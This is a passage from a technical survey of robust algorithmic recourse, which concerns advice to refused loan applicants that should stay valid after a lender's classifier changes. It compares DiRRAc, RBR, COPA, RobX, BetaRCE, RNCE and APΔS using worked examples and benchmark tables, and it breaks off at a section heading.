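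A component can also determine the advice because every available action has a high failure probability under it, even if the component isn't rare. Suppose the applicant's only options are a and an action d that fails with probability 0.40 in an ordinary year and 0.45 after layoffs. The worst-component objective chooses d, because its highest failure probability is 0.45 and a's is 0.50. Compared with a, d lowers the failure probability by five percentage points after layoffs but raises it by thirty in ordinary years.

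*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) attributes the same problem in machine learning to methods that train a model for the worst-off subgroup without subtracting the error that no model could avoid in that subgroup. One can instead measure regret, which here is an action's failure probability in a component minus the lowest that any available action achieves there. Action a has regrets of 0 and 0.05, and d has regrets of 0.30 and 0, so a has the lower maximum regret.

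*Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) proves that minimising worst-case risk can lead to much higher regret than minimising regret directly, by factors that depend on the number of dimensions. That result is for regression, and nobody seems to have tested minimax regret for recourse under several kinds of change. Minimax regret also wouldn't always favour a. Between a and b, it chooses b, because their maximum regrets are 0.30 and 0.10, and it still doesn't account for how likely layoffs are.

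### Components that reward opposite changes

Some kinds of change may call for opposite actions. Suppose an applicant can change only one feature, u, which measures how much of their existing credit they use and is now 0. In the likely component, with mixture weight 0.9, the lender finds that regular borrowers repay well, and the mean score is u − 0.2. In the other component, heavy borrowing has become a sign of trouble, and the mean score is −u − 0.2. The two mean scores always add to −0.4, so at least one is negative at every value of u.

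DiRRAc then has no permitted action, and neither do the versions that use movable mixture weights or the worst component, since all three use the same permitted region. When ρ is zero and the profiles a person can reach form a bounded, convex region, a permitted action exists unless some weighted average of the components' mean classifiers gives no reachable profile a score above zero. In the example, the equal average puts no weight on u and has a cutoff of 0.2, so it refuses everyone.

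The lender might drop the requirement and ask for the best available action anyway. Without an assumption about shape, every action has a worst-case failure probability of 1 in at least one component, so the worst-component objective ranks them all equal. With normal components and a standard deviation of 0.1 for each parameter, u = 0 is best under this objective. An applicant who does nothing fails about 98% of the time in both components. An applicant who moves to u = 0.5 almost always fails in the unlikely component but fails less than 1% of the time in the likely one, or about 10% of the time overall. This is bad advice, since the objective ranks near-certain refusal above a 90% chance of approval because it counts only the unlikely component.

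It is unclear how often this happens in practice. In Jabbari's test with 24 linear models of the German credit data, little of the difficulty of satisfying all the models came from conflicts between them. But those models all described the same data. Layoffs, a change in regulation and an expansion abroad could easily move a classifier in more varied directions.

### Splitting and adding components

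The worst-component objective depends on how the lender divides possible futures into components. Suppose the lender splits mass layoffs into two cases. In three quarters of them, savings remain a good guide to repayment and b fails with probability 0.05. In the other quarter, savings are also a poor guide and b fails with probability 0.65. These average to 0.20, as before. Suppose a fails with probability 0.50 in both cases. The highest failure probability is now 0.65 for b and 0.50 for a, so the lender switches to a, even though the average failure probabilities are still 0.14 for a and 0.20 for b.

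Splitting a component never lowers the worst failure probability, because at least one part must be as bad as the average of the parts. Adding a new component never lowers it either. If a lender puts everything in a single component, the objective reduces to distributionally robust optimisation with one distribution. If the lender keeps splitting until each component holds a single classifier, each failure probability is 0 or 1, and the objective requires approval from every classifier on the list, which is robust optimisation. More generally, Kuhn and colleagues note that if an ambiguity set contains every distribution on a set of outcomes, planning for the worst distribution is the same as planning for the worst outcome. How cautious the worst-component objective is therefore depends largely on how finely the lender divides the classifiers into components.

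*Distributionally Robust Recourse Action* argues that the mixture model isn't a strong assumption, since a normal mixture with enough components can approximate any smooth distribution. This argument supports the average objective, where extra components only refine the estimate. It is weaker for the worst-component objective, where each extra component can change the advice. Choosing the number of components then means deciding how cautious to be. The paper's experiments use an automatic clustering rule to choose the number, and there is no particular reason to expect such a rule to make that decision well. A lender that uses this objective should list only changes that it can describe and has some reason to expect, and should settle the list before checking how it affects the recommended actions.

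### Should the lender ignore the odds?

The best argument for the worst-component objective is that the mixture weights are guesses. If the lender tells the applicant that a has at most a 14% chance of failing, but the true probability of layoffs is 0.4, the correct bound is 26%. The bound for b, at most a 20% chance of failing whichever change occurs, holds for any mixture weights. The worst-component objective also gives the same advice with or without the normal assumption, as long as ρ is the same, because both versions rank actions by z in every component. A lender can therefore use it after describing the possible changes, without knowing their odds or the shape of their distributions.

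The fact that an applicant acts only once is not a strong reason to use the worst failure probability. Someone who spends two years saving £8,000 will live through only one of the ten futures over which the lender averages, but they still do better with a 14% chance of refusal than with a 20% chance. The case for using the worst probability is stronger for a lender or regulator worried about many people failing together. After mass layoffs, up to half of the applicants who followed a could be refused in the same year, compared with a fifth of those who followed b.

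The argument against the rule is that it ignores what the lender knows about the chance of layoffs. Choosing b over a makes sense on average only if that chance is at least one in four, and a lender that has seen layoffs once in ten years has some reason to think it is lower.

Sometimes the action that minimizes the worst failure probability doesn't minimize the average for any choice of mixture weights. Suppose three actions fail with probabilities 0.10 and 0.50, 0.50 and 0.10, and 0.35 and 0.35 in two components. The worst-component objective picks the third action, but for any weights, one of the other two has an average of 0.30 or less. *MixMax* (2024) explains that if the losses are convex, minimax theorems guarantee that the worst-group solution is also the best on average for some mixture, but this guarantee doesn't hold for non-convex losses. Failure probabilities aren't convex in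 general, and a short list of separate actions isn't a convex set, so the guarantee may not apply to recourse.

A method can also balance a predicted change against the worst case. In *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari (2024) consider a lender that has a prediction of its next model, perhaps because it knows it will tighten its policy, but doesn't fully trust the prediction. They measure how much worse an action is than the best possible one, both if the prediction is right and in the worst case, and minimise a weighted sum of the two gaps. In their tests, this produced actions that were better than ROAR's on both measures.

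A lender with several components could do something similar by minimising β times the worst component's failure probability plus 1 − β times the average. In the loan example, it would switch from a to b once β passed one sixth. Movable mixture weights have much the same effect, and they let the lender base ε on the number of past retrainings instead of choosing β by judgement. They seem the better default for a lender with even a rough record of past changes. The worst-component objective makes most sense when there is no such record, the components are all realistic, and some feasible action has a reasonable chance of working in each of them.

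## Other places to put the uncertainty: the data, several actions, or a belief about models

DiRRAc treats the parameters of a linear classifier as uncertain, so, like ROAR, it needs a linear approximation when the classifier is a neural network. Some methods avoid the approximation by treating something else as uncertain, such as the classifier's decisions near the boundary or the network as a whole. Others keep the linear classifier but change what the lender offers.

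### Moving the points near the boundary

Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Bayesian Recourse*, need only the classifier's decisions, so their method, RBR, works with any model.

1. Find the approved people in the training data who are closest to the applicant, and draw a line from the applicant to each of them.
2. Find where each line crosses the boundary, and keep the crossing point that costs least to reach.
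3. Draw 200 artificial profiles from a small ball around that point, and record which ones the classifier approves.
4. Replace each artificial profile with a normal distribution centred on it. The refused profiles now form one mixture and the approved profiles another.
5. Let both mixtures shift by a limited amount, and search within a cost budget for the action with the lowest worst-case odds of refusal.

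Before any shift, the odds of refusal at a profile x are

Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) over the refused profiles, divided by the same sum over the approved profiles,

where σ is the standard deviation of each normal distribution. The odds are low when approved profiles surround x.

RBR uses a Wasserstein distance to measure how far a mixture has shifted in step 5. Turning one distribution into another is like rearranging a pile of sand into a different pile. A transport plan specifies how much sand goes from each place to each other place. The Wasserstein distance is how far the sand moves under the best plan, and its types differ in how they measure this. Type 1 takes the average distance moved, type 2 the root-mean-square distance, and type ∞ the longest distance that any of the sand moves. If 100 equally likely points all sit at zero and one of them moves to 10, the three distances are 0.1,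 1 and 10.

RBR uses type ∞, so each normal distribution in the mixture must separately stay within a Gelbrich distance ε of where it started. The worst case therefore splits into one small problem per artificial profile, where the two unknowns are how far its centre moves and how much it spreads out. Refused profiles move towards x and approved ones move away.

If an action lies 2 units from a single refused profile and 1 unit from a single approved one, with σ = 1 and two features, the odds of refusal are 0.22, a probability of 18%. With ε = 0.5 for both mixtures, the worst-case odds are about 1.3, a probability of about 56%.

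RBR guarantees that no mixtures within these limits give the action higher odds of refusal. But the odds describe a cloud of artificial profiles and aren't the probability that the lender's next classifier will refuse. A known error rate in the lender's records doesn't give a value for ε, because the profiles aren't those records. The guarantee also assumes that the shares of refused and approved profiles stay the same.

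In the experiments, the ball had a radius of 0.2, so no two artificial profiles were more than 0.4 apart. The non-zero values of ε were 0.5 and 1. Either value is enough to bring every refused profile at least as close to x as any approved one. If the ball holds equal numbers of refused and approved profiles, the worst-case odds are then at least even for every possible action. RBR can still rank actions by these odds, but a lender can't read them as a level of risk.

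Nguyen and colleagues tested RBR on a small neural network with artificial data, German credit records, small-business loans and Give Me Some Credit. They retrained the network 100 times, each time on the old training data plus a random fifth of the newer data. RBR traded off cost and future validity as well as or better than the gradient method and two versions of ROAR. The test was fairly gentle because every retrained network was still trained partly on the old data. For Give Me Some Credit, the "newer" data were a random half of the same records.

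RBR and DiRRAc both use mixtures, but their components represent different things. Each component in DiRRAc is a kind of future, such as mass layoffs, with a probability attached. In RBR, each is one artificial profile, weighted equally with the others in its class. Adding profiles therefore describes the present boundary in more detail but doesn't add a scenario.

### A more cautious stand-in

In *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse*, Bui and colleagues also sample artificial profiles around the boundary, but they use them to build a better linear stand-in. They compute the mean and covariance of the refused profiles and of the approved ones, then place a straight boundary between the two clusters. Coverage is the distance from the approved cluster's mean to the boundary, and validity is the distance from the refused cluster's mean, each measured relative to that cluster's spread.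 (This validity describes the stand-in, whereas current and future validity describe an action.) They choose the boundary that makes the smaller of the two distances as large as possible.

They prove that this boundary also minimises the worst misclassification rate over all distributions with the same means and covariances. By Cantelli's inequality, a distance of 5 on both sides means the stand-in misclassifies at most 1/26 (about 4%) of either cluster.

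To prepare for model shift, they let the refused cluster's covariance grow, which pushes the boundary towards the approved side. An ordinary search then finds the nearest action beyond the new boundary. How the boundary moves depends on the measure of change in covariance. In their example, the measure inside the Gelbrich distance tilts the boundary, and the distance from the refused mean to the boundary falls from 5 to 4.5 as the allowed change grows without limit. The Fisher–Rao distance, which doesn't depend on the units of the features, raises it from 5 to 10, so they use Fisher–Rao.

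The size of the small ball that the artificial profiles came from limits the extra margin this protection adds, however large a change the lender wants to guard against. If the two clusters have the same covariance, the boundary starts halfway between their means. A Fisher–Rao radius of 1 moves it to 62% of the way from the refused mean to the approved mean, and a radius of 10 moves it to 99%. It never passes the approved mean, which lies inside the ball.

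The final search can use the integer program of Ustun and colleagues, which handles yes-or-no features properly. With that program and a neural network as the classifier, the new stand-in raised future validity on the Portuguese school data to 95%, compared with 38% to 49% for three stand-ins based on LIME. Its recommendations also had a higher cost, 9.6 compared with 3.2 to 4.4. On small-business loans, its future validity was only 50%, but the other stand-ins reached at most 17%. The theory guarantees only how well the stand-in separates today's artificial profiles when their spread changes. It gives no probability that a later network will approve.

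### A different distance between distributions

*Kernel Distributionally Robust Recourse Action* (NeurIPS 2025) also uses an ambiguity set, but defines it by maximum mean discrepancy. This is the largest difference between a function's average under one distribution and its average under another, taken over a family of functions. A kernel, a formula for how similar two points are, determines the family. With common kernels such as the Gaussian, the discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical. A small ball therefore restricts a distribution's shape as well as its mean and covariance, whereas the Gelbrich ball restricts only the mean and covariance.

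The result is a convex program. A Bayesian extension combines the data with prior beliefs about the process that produced them, so the ball can be smaller. The conference abstract reports higher validity than existing methods on the German, small-business and student data, at competitive or lower cost, but gives no figures. The protection covers only distributions inside the ball, which depend on the choice of kernel.

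### Several actions at once

People with identical records may find different changes easy, so a lender might offer a list of actions. Bui, Nguyen and Nguyen (2022), in *Counterfactual Plans under Distributional Ambiguity*, call such a list a counterfactual plan. A plan is valid under a classifier only if the classifier approves every action in it.

This definition is demanding. Suppose the lender offers the loan applicant both a and b from the previous section, whose worst-case failure probabilities under ordinary retraining (ρ = 0) are 10% and 20%. The plan's worst-case failure probability is then between 20%, since b alone can fail that often, and 30%, the sum of the two. But the applicant carries out only one action and faces only that action's risk. Adding an action can never make a plan more likely to be valid, even though the extra option doesn't harm people who ignore it. The definition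 makes sense if the lender doesn't know which action the person will choose and wants to promise that every action on the list will work.

Bui and colleagues assume a linear classifier whose parameters follow some distribution in a Gelbrich ball like DiRRAc's. They calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability that the plan is valid, each by solving a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which some of the unknowns are matrices that can't have negative eigenvalues. When the plan has a single action, the lower bound is one minus DiRRAc's worst-case failure probability.

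At most one of the two bounds is informative, because the upper bound is 1 if the average classifier approves every action, and the lower bound is 0 if it refuses any of them. This suggests two ways to correct an existing plan.

- If the average classifier gives an action a score below some small target, move the action the shortest distance that reaches the target. With a target of 0.2, (0.8, 0.65) becomes (0.92, 0.81).
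- If the average classifier approves everything, pick the actions that contribute most to failure under the worst distribution. Move each by at most a fixed distance so as to maximise z (its average score in standard deviations).

These corrections are heuristics because maximising the lower bound directly is too hard. Bui and colleagues also build plans from scratch with a method called COPA, which trades off the average cost of the actions, their variety and the lowest z among them.

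They tested plans of five actions on the same three kinds of shift that Upadhyay and colleagues used. They estimated the ball from 1,000 logistic regressions, each trained on a random half of the current data, and set ρ to 0.01. They then measured validity on 1,000 classifiers trained on halves of the shifted data. DiCE is an earlier method for producing varied counterfactuals. The correction is the second one above.

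| Shift | DiCE: lower bound | DiCE: validity | DiCE corrected: lower bound | DiCE corrected: validity | COPA: lower bound | COPA: validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 64.9% | 99.6% | 75.0% | 99.9% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Time | 94.6% | 80.1% | 96.6% | 94.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Place | 54.9% | 40.8% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 99.8% | 100% |

The correction helped a lot even though it moved only three actions per plan, by at most 0.1 each. COPA did better still. Its cost was lower than DiCE's for the shift over time and about a quarter higher for the shift in location.

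The lower bounds did not hold, however. For the shift over time, DiCE's plans had an average lower bound of 94.6% but were valid only 80.1% of the time. That can't happen if the later classifiers come from a distribution inside the ball, so the real shift must have gone outside the ball estimated from the earlier records. COPA's plans stayed valid because they had enough margin, not because the bound guaranteed it.

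### A belief about networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, instead of one fixed set of weights. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, use this distribution to look for actions that would lead to approval under many plausible networks. An action is δ-safe if its approval probability, averaged over the posterior, exceeds 1 − δ. It is ε-robust if the variance of the approval probability across networks is at most ε. Their search also favours profiles that resemble the training data.

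These conditions limit the probability that the action fails. Suppose the lender approves when a network's predicted probability is above one half, and δ = 0.05. At most 10% of the networks in the posterior can then lead to a refusal, because a larger share would pull the average prediction below 0.95. If the variance is also at most 0.01, Cantelli's inequality lowers the limit to about 5%.

That covers networks consistent with today's data. For a retrained network, Duell and Fan prove that the new average approval probability is at least

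(1 − δ) − 2√(KL/2),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new posterior is from the old one. With δ = 0.05, the average stays above one half as long as KL is below about 0.10. Their proof is looser than it needs to be. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the factor of 2 can go, and the limit on KL rises to about 0.40.

Even the improved limit is small. If the posterior is normal and only its means move, a KL of 0.40 allows a total movement of 0.9 posterior standard deviations. If that movement is spread evenly over 1,000 weights, each moves less than 0.03 of a standard deviation. Duell and Fan tested the bound by training a network on 95% of a breast-cancer dataset, then adding 1% of the data at a time and updating only the last layer with a very small step size. KL stayed below 0.0005, and the bound, about 0.97 to 0.98, held every time. They acknowledge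 that the bound is useful only when updates are this small. A lender also can't calculate KL until it has retrained, so it can't tell an applicant in advance how much protection the theorem gives.

Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, replace the posterior with a collection of retrained models. Their method, CROCE, trains 40 models on random resamples of the data and averages their predicted probabilities of approval for each person. It then trains a normalising flow, a type of generative model, to learn which profiles are typical at each level of this average. For a refused applicant, it searches for a nearby profile that is typical of people whose average is at least γ. The lender can change γ without retraining anything.

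Kostrzewa and colleagues describe γ as the minimum share of models that must agree, but the method uses the average probability. If 20 models give a profile a probability of 1 and the other 20 give it 0.4, the average is 0.7, yet half the models still give the unfavorable result. Kostrzewa and colleagues report better robustness than existing methods, but they note that an action's validity has no formal guarantee because it depends on how well the flow has learned the data. The 40 models also come only from resamples of the present records, as do the classifiers that DiRRAc uses for its estimates.

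## What tests on changed classifiers show

Researchers test robust advice by generating it from one classifier, training others that might replace that classifier, and counting how many of them would approve the people who followed the advice. The result depends heavily on which replacements they train. The DiRRAc experiments use replacements trained on corrected records, later records or records from another place. A benchmark published in 2026 covers a wider range of replacements and several other methods, but not DiRRAc.

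### DiRRAc on linear classifiers

*Distributionally Robust Recourse Action* uses the same three data sources as ROAR's tests and splits the small-business loans at the end of 2006.

1. Train a logistic regression on the original data and find the people it refuses.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the future parameters from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the original data. Use a single component and a radius ρ of 0.1.
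3. Find the smallest budget that permits any action for each person, add 1.0 to it, and run DiRRAc.
4. Train 100 test classifiers, each on a random 20% of the shifted data, and record the share that approve each action.

Each cell in the table gives future validity, with the average l1 cost in brackets.

| Data | Integer program | Gradient method | ROAR | DiRRAc | DiRRAc, normal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
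| German credit (correction) | 0.76 (0.61) | 0.82 (0.81) | 0.94 (3.88) | 0.99 (1.62) | 0.99 (1.62) |
| Small-business loans (time) | 0.41 (0.61) | 0.55 (2.30) | 1.00 (3.10) | 1.00 (1.74) | 0.99 (1.60) |
| Portuguese students (place) | 0.48 (0.29) | 0.53 (0.60) | 0.94 (2.02) | 0.95 (1.55) | 0.74 (0.78) |

All the methods had a current validity of 1.00. DiRRAc's future validity was at least as high as ROAR's, and its l1 cost was 42% to 77% of ROAR's. DiRRAc also had the better trade-off when the experimenters varied its budget and ROAR's cost penalty.

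Part of this gap comes from how the experiments measure cost. In l2 (straight-line) distance, DiRRAc's actions have costs of 1.25, 1.34 and 1.07, compared with 1.61, 1.35 and 0.96 for ROAR's. The costs are almost equal on the small-business loans, and ROAR's is lower on the student data. ROAR apparently spreads its changes over more features, which raises the l1 cost more than the l2 cost. ROAR is also a fairly weak baseline because its search has shortcomings.

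People still have to make large changes to follow DiRRAc's advice. On the German data, its action has an l1 cost of 1.62. The experiments rescale each continuous feature to run from 0 to 1, so this is like moving one feature across its whole range and another across 62%. The cost is 2.7 times that of the integer program's action, and the ratio reaches 5.3 on the student data.

The normal version's poor result on the student data is odd, because the two versions should recommend the same action when there is only one component. The normal version's actions had an average cost of only 0.78, although the experiment's listed settings add 1.0 to the smallest workable budget, so the search probably stopped early. Under the normal assumption, the calculated failure probability is nearly zero once an action is a few standard deviations past the boundary, which leaves a gradient search almost no slope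 to follow. The bound for any distribution falls more slowly, so the search keeps going. If this is right, the general version did better here because it moved people further, and the shape of the real distribution mattered little.

Another experiment used the present parameters and an assumed variance of 0.1 for each parameter, instead of estimates from the 100 refitted classifiers. DiRRAc's future validity was then 0.96, 1.00 and 0.97, at l1 costs of 1.48, 1.64 and 1.81, so it did about as well as with a covariance matrix estimated from data. In principle, a lender gains from knowing which parameters are volatile, but these tests show little sign of that gain.

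The small-business features again include the amount charged off, which no applicant could change. A further test added actionability constraints, such as fixing personal status on the German data and letting age only increase. Everyone still had recourse, and DiRRAc's costs hardly changed.

### DiRRAc on neural networks

For neural networks, the experiments run LIME ten times around each refused person and use the mean and covariance of the ten linear stand-ins. This covariance measures how much LIME's output varies between random samples, not how a retrained network might differ from the present one. Ten stand-ins are also too few for the small-business data, which have 13 features, so the estimated uncertainty is exactly zero in some directions.

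The test networks were fairly similar to the present one, since each was trained on all the original training data plus a random tenth of the shifted data. The table compares DiRRAc with ROAR, which also used LIME, and with RBR, Nguyen and colleagues' method, which uses artificial profiles near the boundary.

| Data | Method | Current validity | Future validity | l1 cost | l2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
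| German credit | DiRRAc | 0.78 | 0.75 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| | RBR | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| | ROAR | 0.60 | 0.69 | 2.52 | 1.25 |
| Small-business loans | DiRRAc | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| | RBR | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.42 | 0.59 |
| | ROAR | 0.97 | 0.97 | 4.05 | 1.45 |
| Portuguese students | DiRRAc | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| | RBR | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 0.42 |
| | ROAR | 0.97 | 0.95 | 6.30 | 1.97 |

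DiRRAc had higher future validity than RBR on two of the three datasets, but its actions were about twice as long as RBR's, or longer, in straight-line distance, so neither method is clearly better.

On the German data, the present network rejects 22% of the actions DiRRAc recommends. *Distributionally Robust Recourse Action* plays this down because future validity matters most when the model is going to change. That's true for the applicant, but a lender can instantly check an action against its present network, and it could hardly recommend a profile it would reject today. If it withholds those actions, more than a fifth of the people it rejects get no advice.

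### What the DiRRAc experiments leave untested

The results so far use a single component. To test mixtures, the experimenters clustered the 100 refitted classifiers into five groups for the German data, four for the small-business loans and six for the students, and used each group as a component. Future validity was 0.99, 1.00 and 0.96, almost the same as with a single component. The l1 cost rose slightly, to 1.73, 1.83 and 1.59, although the accompanying text describes it as smaller.

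These components don't represent different kinds of change, such as mass layoffs, because all 100 classifiers come from heavily overlapping samples of the same records. The parameters of logistic regressions repeated this way tend to follow a single, roughly normal distribution. Splitting them into six components leaves about 17 classifiers from which to estimate each covariance matrix. The finding that extra components make little difference is therefore almost no evidence of how well DiRRAc would work for a lender that lists real scenarios.

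The only test with named shifts compares DiRRAc with ROAR on artificial data with two features. The experimenters moved the centre of the refused group in some runs and widened its spread in others. DiRRAc's components came from simulations of the same kinds of shift, so it had much better information than a lender would have.

No experiments test the worst-component objective or movable mixture weights, so the case for both rests on the formulas and on examples like the choice between actions a and b. The results also omit the worst-case failure probabilities that DiRRAc calculates, so readers can't check whether actual failure rates stayed below them. That check matters because the lower bounds for counterfactual plans, which use the same kind of ball, did not hold on the small-business loans.

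### Eight kinds of change for every method

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, point out that the inventors of each method choose the changed classifiers on which they test it, so scores for different methods measure different things. Their benchmark tests every method on the same changed classifiers, using four datasets: breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality, and HELOC, the home-equity credit data from FICO.

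For each dataset, Kostrzewa and Zięba trained five base networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They then made 25 changed versions of each base network for each of eight kinds of change, or 1,000 changed networks per dataset. Each method produced one action per refused person, and they checked that action against every changed version of the network. They used none of these versions to generate actions or tune a method.

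The tests measured the size of each kind of change by how often the changed network's decisions on ordinary test records differed from its base network's.

| Kind of change | What it does | Decisions that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Resamples the training records with replacement | 4.92% |
| Architecture | Alters the width or depth of the network | 4.69% |
| New initialisation | Starts training from other random weights | 4.57% |
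| Label update | Flips the labels of 1% to 10% of the training records | 3.69% |
| Training configuration | Alters the optimiser or its settings | 3.10% |
| Data addition | Adds records from a reserved pool | 2.18% |
| Data deletion | Removes 1% to 10% of the training records | 1.87% |
| Parameter perturbation | Nudges each weight at random within a small limit | 0.95% |

Several robust methods are designed for the smallest change. Random starting weights, which don't depend on the world or the data, matter almost five times as much.

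The benchmark compares six robust methods, including ROAR (with LIME) and RBR, with two baselines: the gradient method of Wachter and colleagues and a search for the nearest approved person in the training data. DiRRAc isn't in this benchmark or among the 27 methods in another, *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026).

### RobX, BetaRCE, RNCE and APΔS

Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, designed RobX for models that combine many decision trees, but it works with almost any classifier because it needs only predictions. RobX starts from an action produced by another method and draws 1,000 random profiles close to it. The stability score is the average predicted probability of approval among these profiles minus its standard deviation. If the score is below a threshold τ, RobX moves the action step by step towards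 a nearby training record that meets the threshold, until the action meets it too.

Dutta and colleagues also use Cantelli's inequality, to prove that an action that passes the stability test with threshold τ later fails with probability at most V²/(V² + (τ − 0.5)²), where V is an upper limit on the standard deviation of future predictions. With τ = 0.8 and V = 0.1, the limit is 10%. But the proof assumes that the average future prediction is higher than the stability score, which is most of what needs proving. It also covers only training records that pass the test, whereas RobX usually returns a profile partway to one. The method has also been hard to reproduce. *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) describes rebuilding RobX from scratch because there was no public code, and revising a step that seemed to contain a typo.

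*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) presents BetaRCE, a method in which the lender describes the changes it expects and trains a sample of classifiers that reflect them. BetaRCE counts how many of these classifiers approve an action and uses Bayesian statistics to turn the count into a lower bound on the probability of approval. If the bound is too low, it searches nearby for an action that passes. The benchmark uses 32 classifiers, 95% confidence and a target of 0.9. The bound is about 0.94 if all 32 classifiers approve and about 0.88 if one refuses, so an action passes only if all 32 approve it.

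RNCE and APΔS work directly on the network's parameters. RNCE, from *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), replaces every weight with an interval, such as 0.6 ± 0.005, and computes the lowest and highest outputs that any combination of weights in these intervals could produce. If even the lowest output is an approval, the action is certified, meaning it is proven to work for every network whose weights lie in these intervals. For a linear classifier, this condition is the same as the one for a box-shaped uncertainty set. RNCE assembles a set of robust profiles once, then looks up a suitable one for each person.

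*Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) proves that checking such robustness exactly is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it probably doesn't exist. The paper's method, APΔS, instead checks a random sample of parameter changes, 1,378 in the benchmark's settings. If fewer than 99.5% of all changes within the limit led to approval, the chance that all 1,378 would do so would be about one in a thousand. Approval after every sampled change therefore supports a guarantee that at least 99.5% of changes lead to approval, though only for random changes within that limit.

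### A certificate for one change and a failure under another

On the breast cancer data, 94% of APΔS's actions still worked after small random changes to the classifier's weights, but only 11% did after retraining from a new random start and 16% after a change of architecture. RBR's rate ranged from 62% after bootstrap retraining to 98% after small weight changes. The gradient method, which isn't designed to be robust, ranged from 50% to 96%. A test that only makes small changes to the weights would therefore make almost any method look robust.

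None of this contradicts APΔS's guarantee, which covers only networks whose weights are close to those of the present one. Two networks that start training from different random weights can make similar predictions and still end up with entirely different weights, so one can fall outside the guarantee for the other. Turbal and colleagues similarly object that many robust methods protect only a neighbourhood of a single model.

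APΔS can fail to find any action when its limit is larger. Kostrzewa and Zięba set the limit by simulating ten small updates of each network and measuring how far any weight moved, which gave about 0.0075 on the breast cancer data. When they instead measured how far the weights differ between networks retrained from fresh starting points, the limit was between 0.62 and 0.71, more than 80 times as large. APΔS then found no action for any of the 15 cases they tried, and none on the diabetes data.

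The rehearsal also seems to explain why APΔS did much better on HELOC than on breast cancer. Averaged over all eight kinds of change, its actions survived 94.7% of the time on HELOC and 58.5% on breast cancer. Each rehearsal was one pass over a reserved pool of records, 829 for HELOC and 57 for breast cancer. A longer pass moves the weights further, which gives a larger limit (about 0.048 on HELOC) and a bigger margin. A lender that rehearsed with too few records would get less protection, and the certificate would not show it.

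RNCE's certificate covers changes of only 0.005 in each weight, but its actions still worked at least 95% of the time for every dataset and kind of change. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to how they retrained their networks, and warn that other ways of retraining could make many of the same actions fail without contradicting the certificate. Across the same tests, BetaRCE's actions worked more than 91% of the time, although its 32 classifiers came only from bootstrap retraining, and RobX's worked at least 99.4% of the time.

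BetaRCE's guarantee depends on the lender correctly describing how the classifier might change. When Stępka and colleagues built actions for one kind of change and tested them on another, the share that still worked sometimes dropped by up to four percentage points. They changed only the network's architecture, its random seed or the sample of records, and did not test a harder case such as a recession.

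This is also the main weakness of the 2026 benchmark. Its eight kinds of change all draw on a single fixed collection of records, so even "data addition" means adding more records of the same sort. The DiRRAc experiments do include changes over time and between places, but they test fewer methods and, for linear models, don't test anything like a change of architecture. Dutta and colleagues doubt that advice should survive a drastic change. They prove that for any tree-based model there is another under which every recommended action fails, and they suggest that a lender's advice ought to change after a major economic shift. That is reasonable for new applicants, but it doesn't help someone who has already followed the old advice for two years.

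### How much further people have to move

The table gives averages over all eight kinds of change. Empirical robustness is the share of changed networks that approve an action, counting only actions that the base network approves. Distance is the average change per feature, relative to how much that feature typically varies.

| Method | HELOC: robustness | HELOC: distance | Breast cancer: robustness | Breast cancer: distance |
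|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient method | 52.1% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 1.16 |
| Nearest approved person | 83.1% | 0.86 | 94.8% | 1.55 |
| RBR | 66.8% | 0.49 | 77.1% | 1.10 |
| ROAR | 92.7% | 0.48 | 94.9% | 1.23 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.36 | 58.5% | 0.69 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.92 | 97.0% | 1.86 |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 0.95 | 98.5% | 1.57 |
| RobX, lower threshold | 100.0% | 0.96 | 99.9% | 1.92 |
| RobX, higher threshold | 100.0% | 1.37 | 100.0% | 2.62 |

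The gradient method's results show how fragile actions near the boundary are. The eight kinds of change altered about 3% of ordinary decisions on average but invalidated 48% of the method's actions on HELOC.

The most robust methods usually require larger changes, but not always. On HELOC, APΔS recommended smaller changes than the gradient method, and they were far more robust. Most of the benefit also comes before the most cautious setting. Raising RobX's threshold on HELOC increased the distance by 43% without a detectable gain in robustness. A lender that chose the method with the highest score would ask applicants for that extra effort without evidence that it helps.

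Dutta and colleagues understate this cost when they call the increase slight for methods that look for the closest action. In their HELOC test, RobX raised the validity of one such method's actions from 18.7% to 100%, but the l1 cost rose about eightfold, from 0.19 to 1.55. They also tried requiring a higher predicted probability of approval. For another method, raising the requirement from 0.5 to 0.7 increased validity from 29.5% to 92.2% at a cost of 0.59, compared with 1.52 for RobX. They object that the resulting profiles look less like real people's, which is a fair point, since an unrealistic profile may be impossible to reach. But raising the required probability is much simpler, and any new method should have to outperform it.

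Distance alone also may not show how many things a person has to change. When Ahmed and colleagues tested ROAR and RBR on the Give Me Some Credit data, the methods' actions changed all 20 of the classifier's inputs, apparently including sex and age group, which the benchmark lists as immutable. An action that requires changing immutable traits isn't recourse, even if many future classifiers would approve it.

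### Coverage, current validity and the final score

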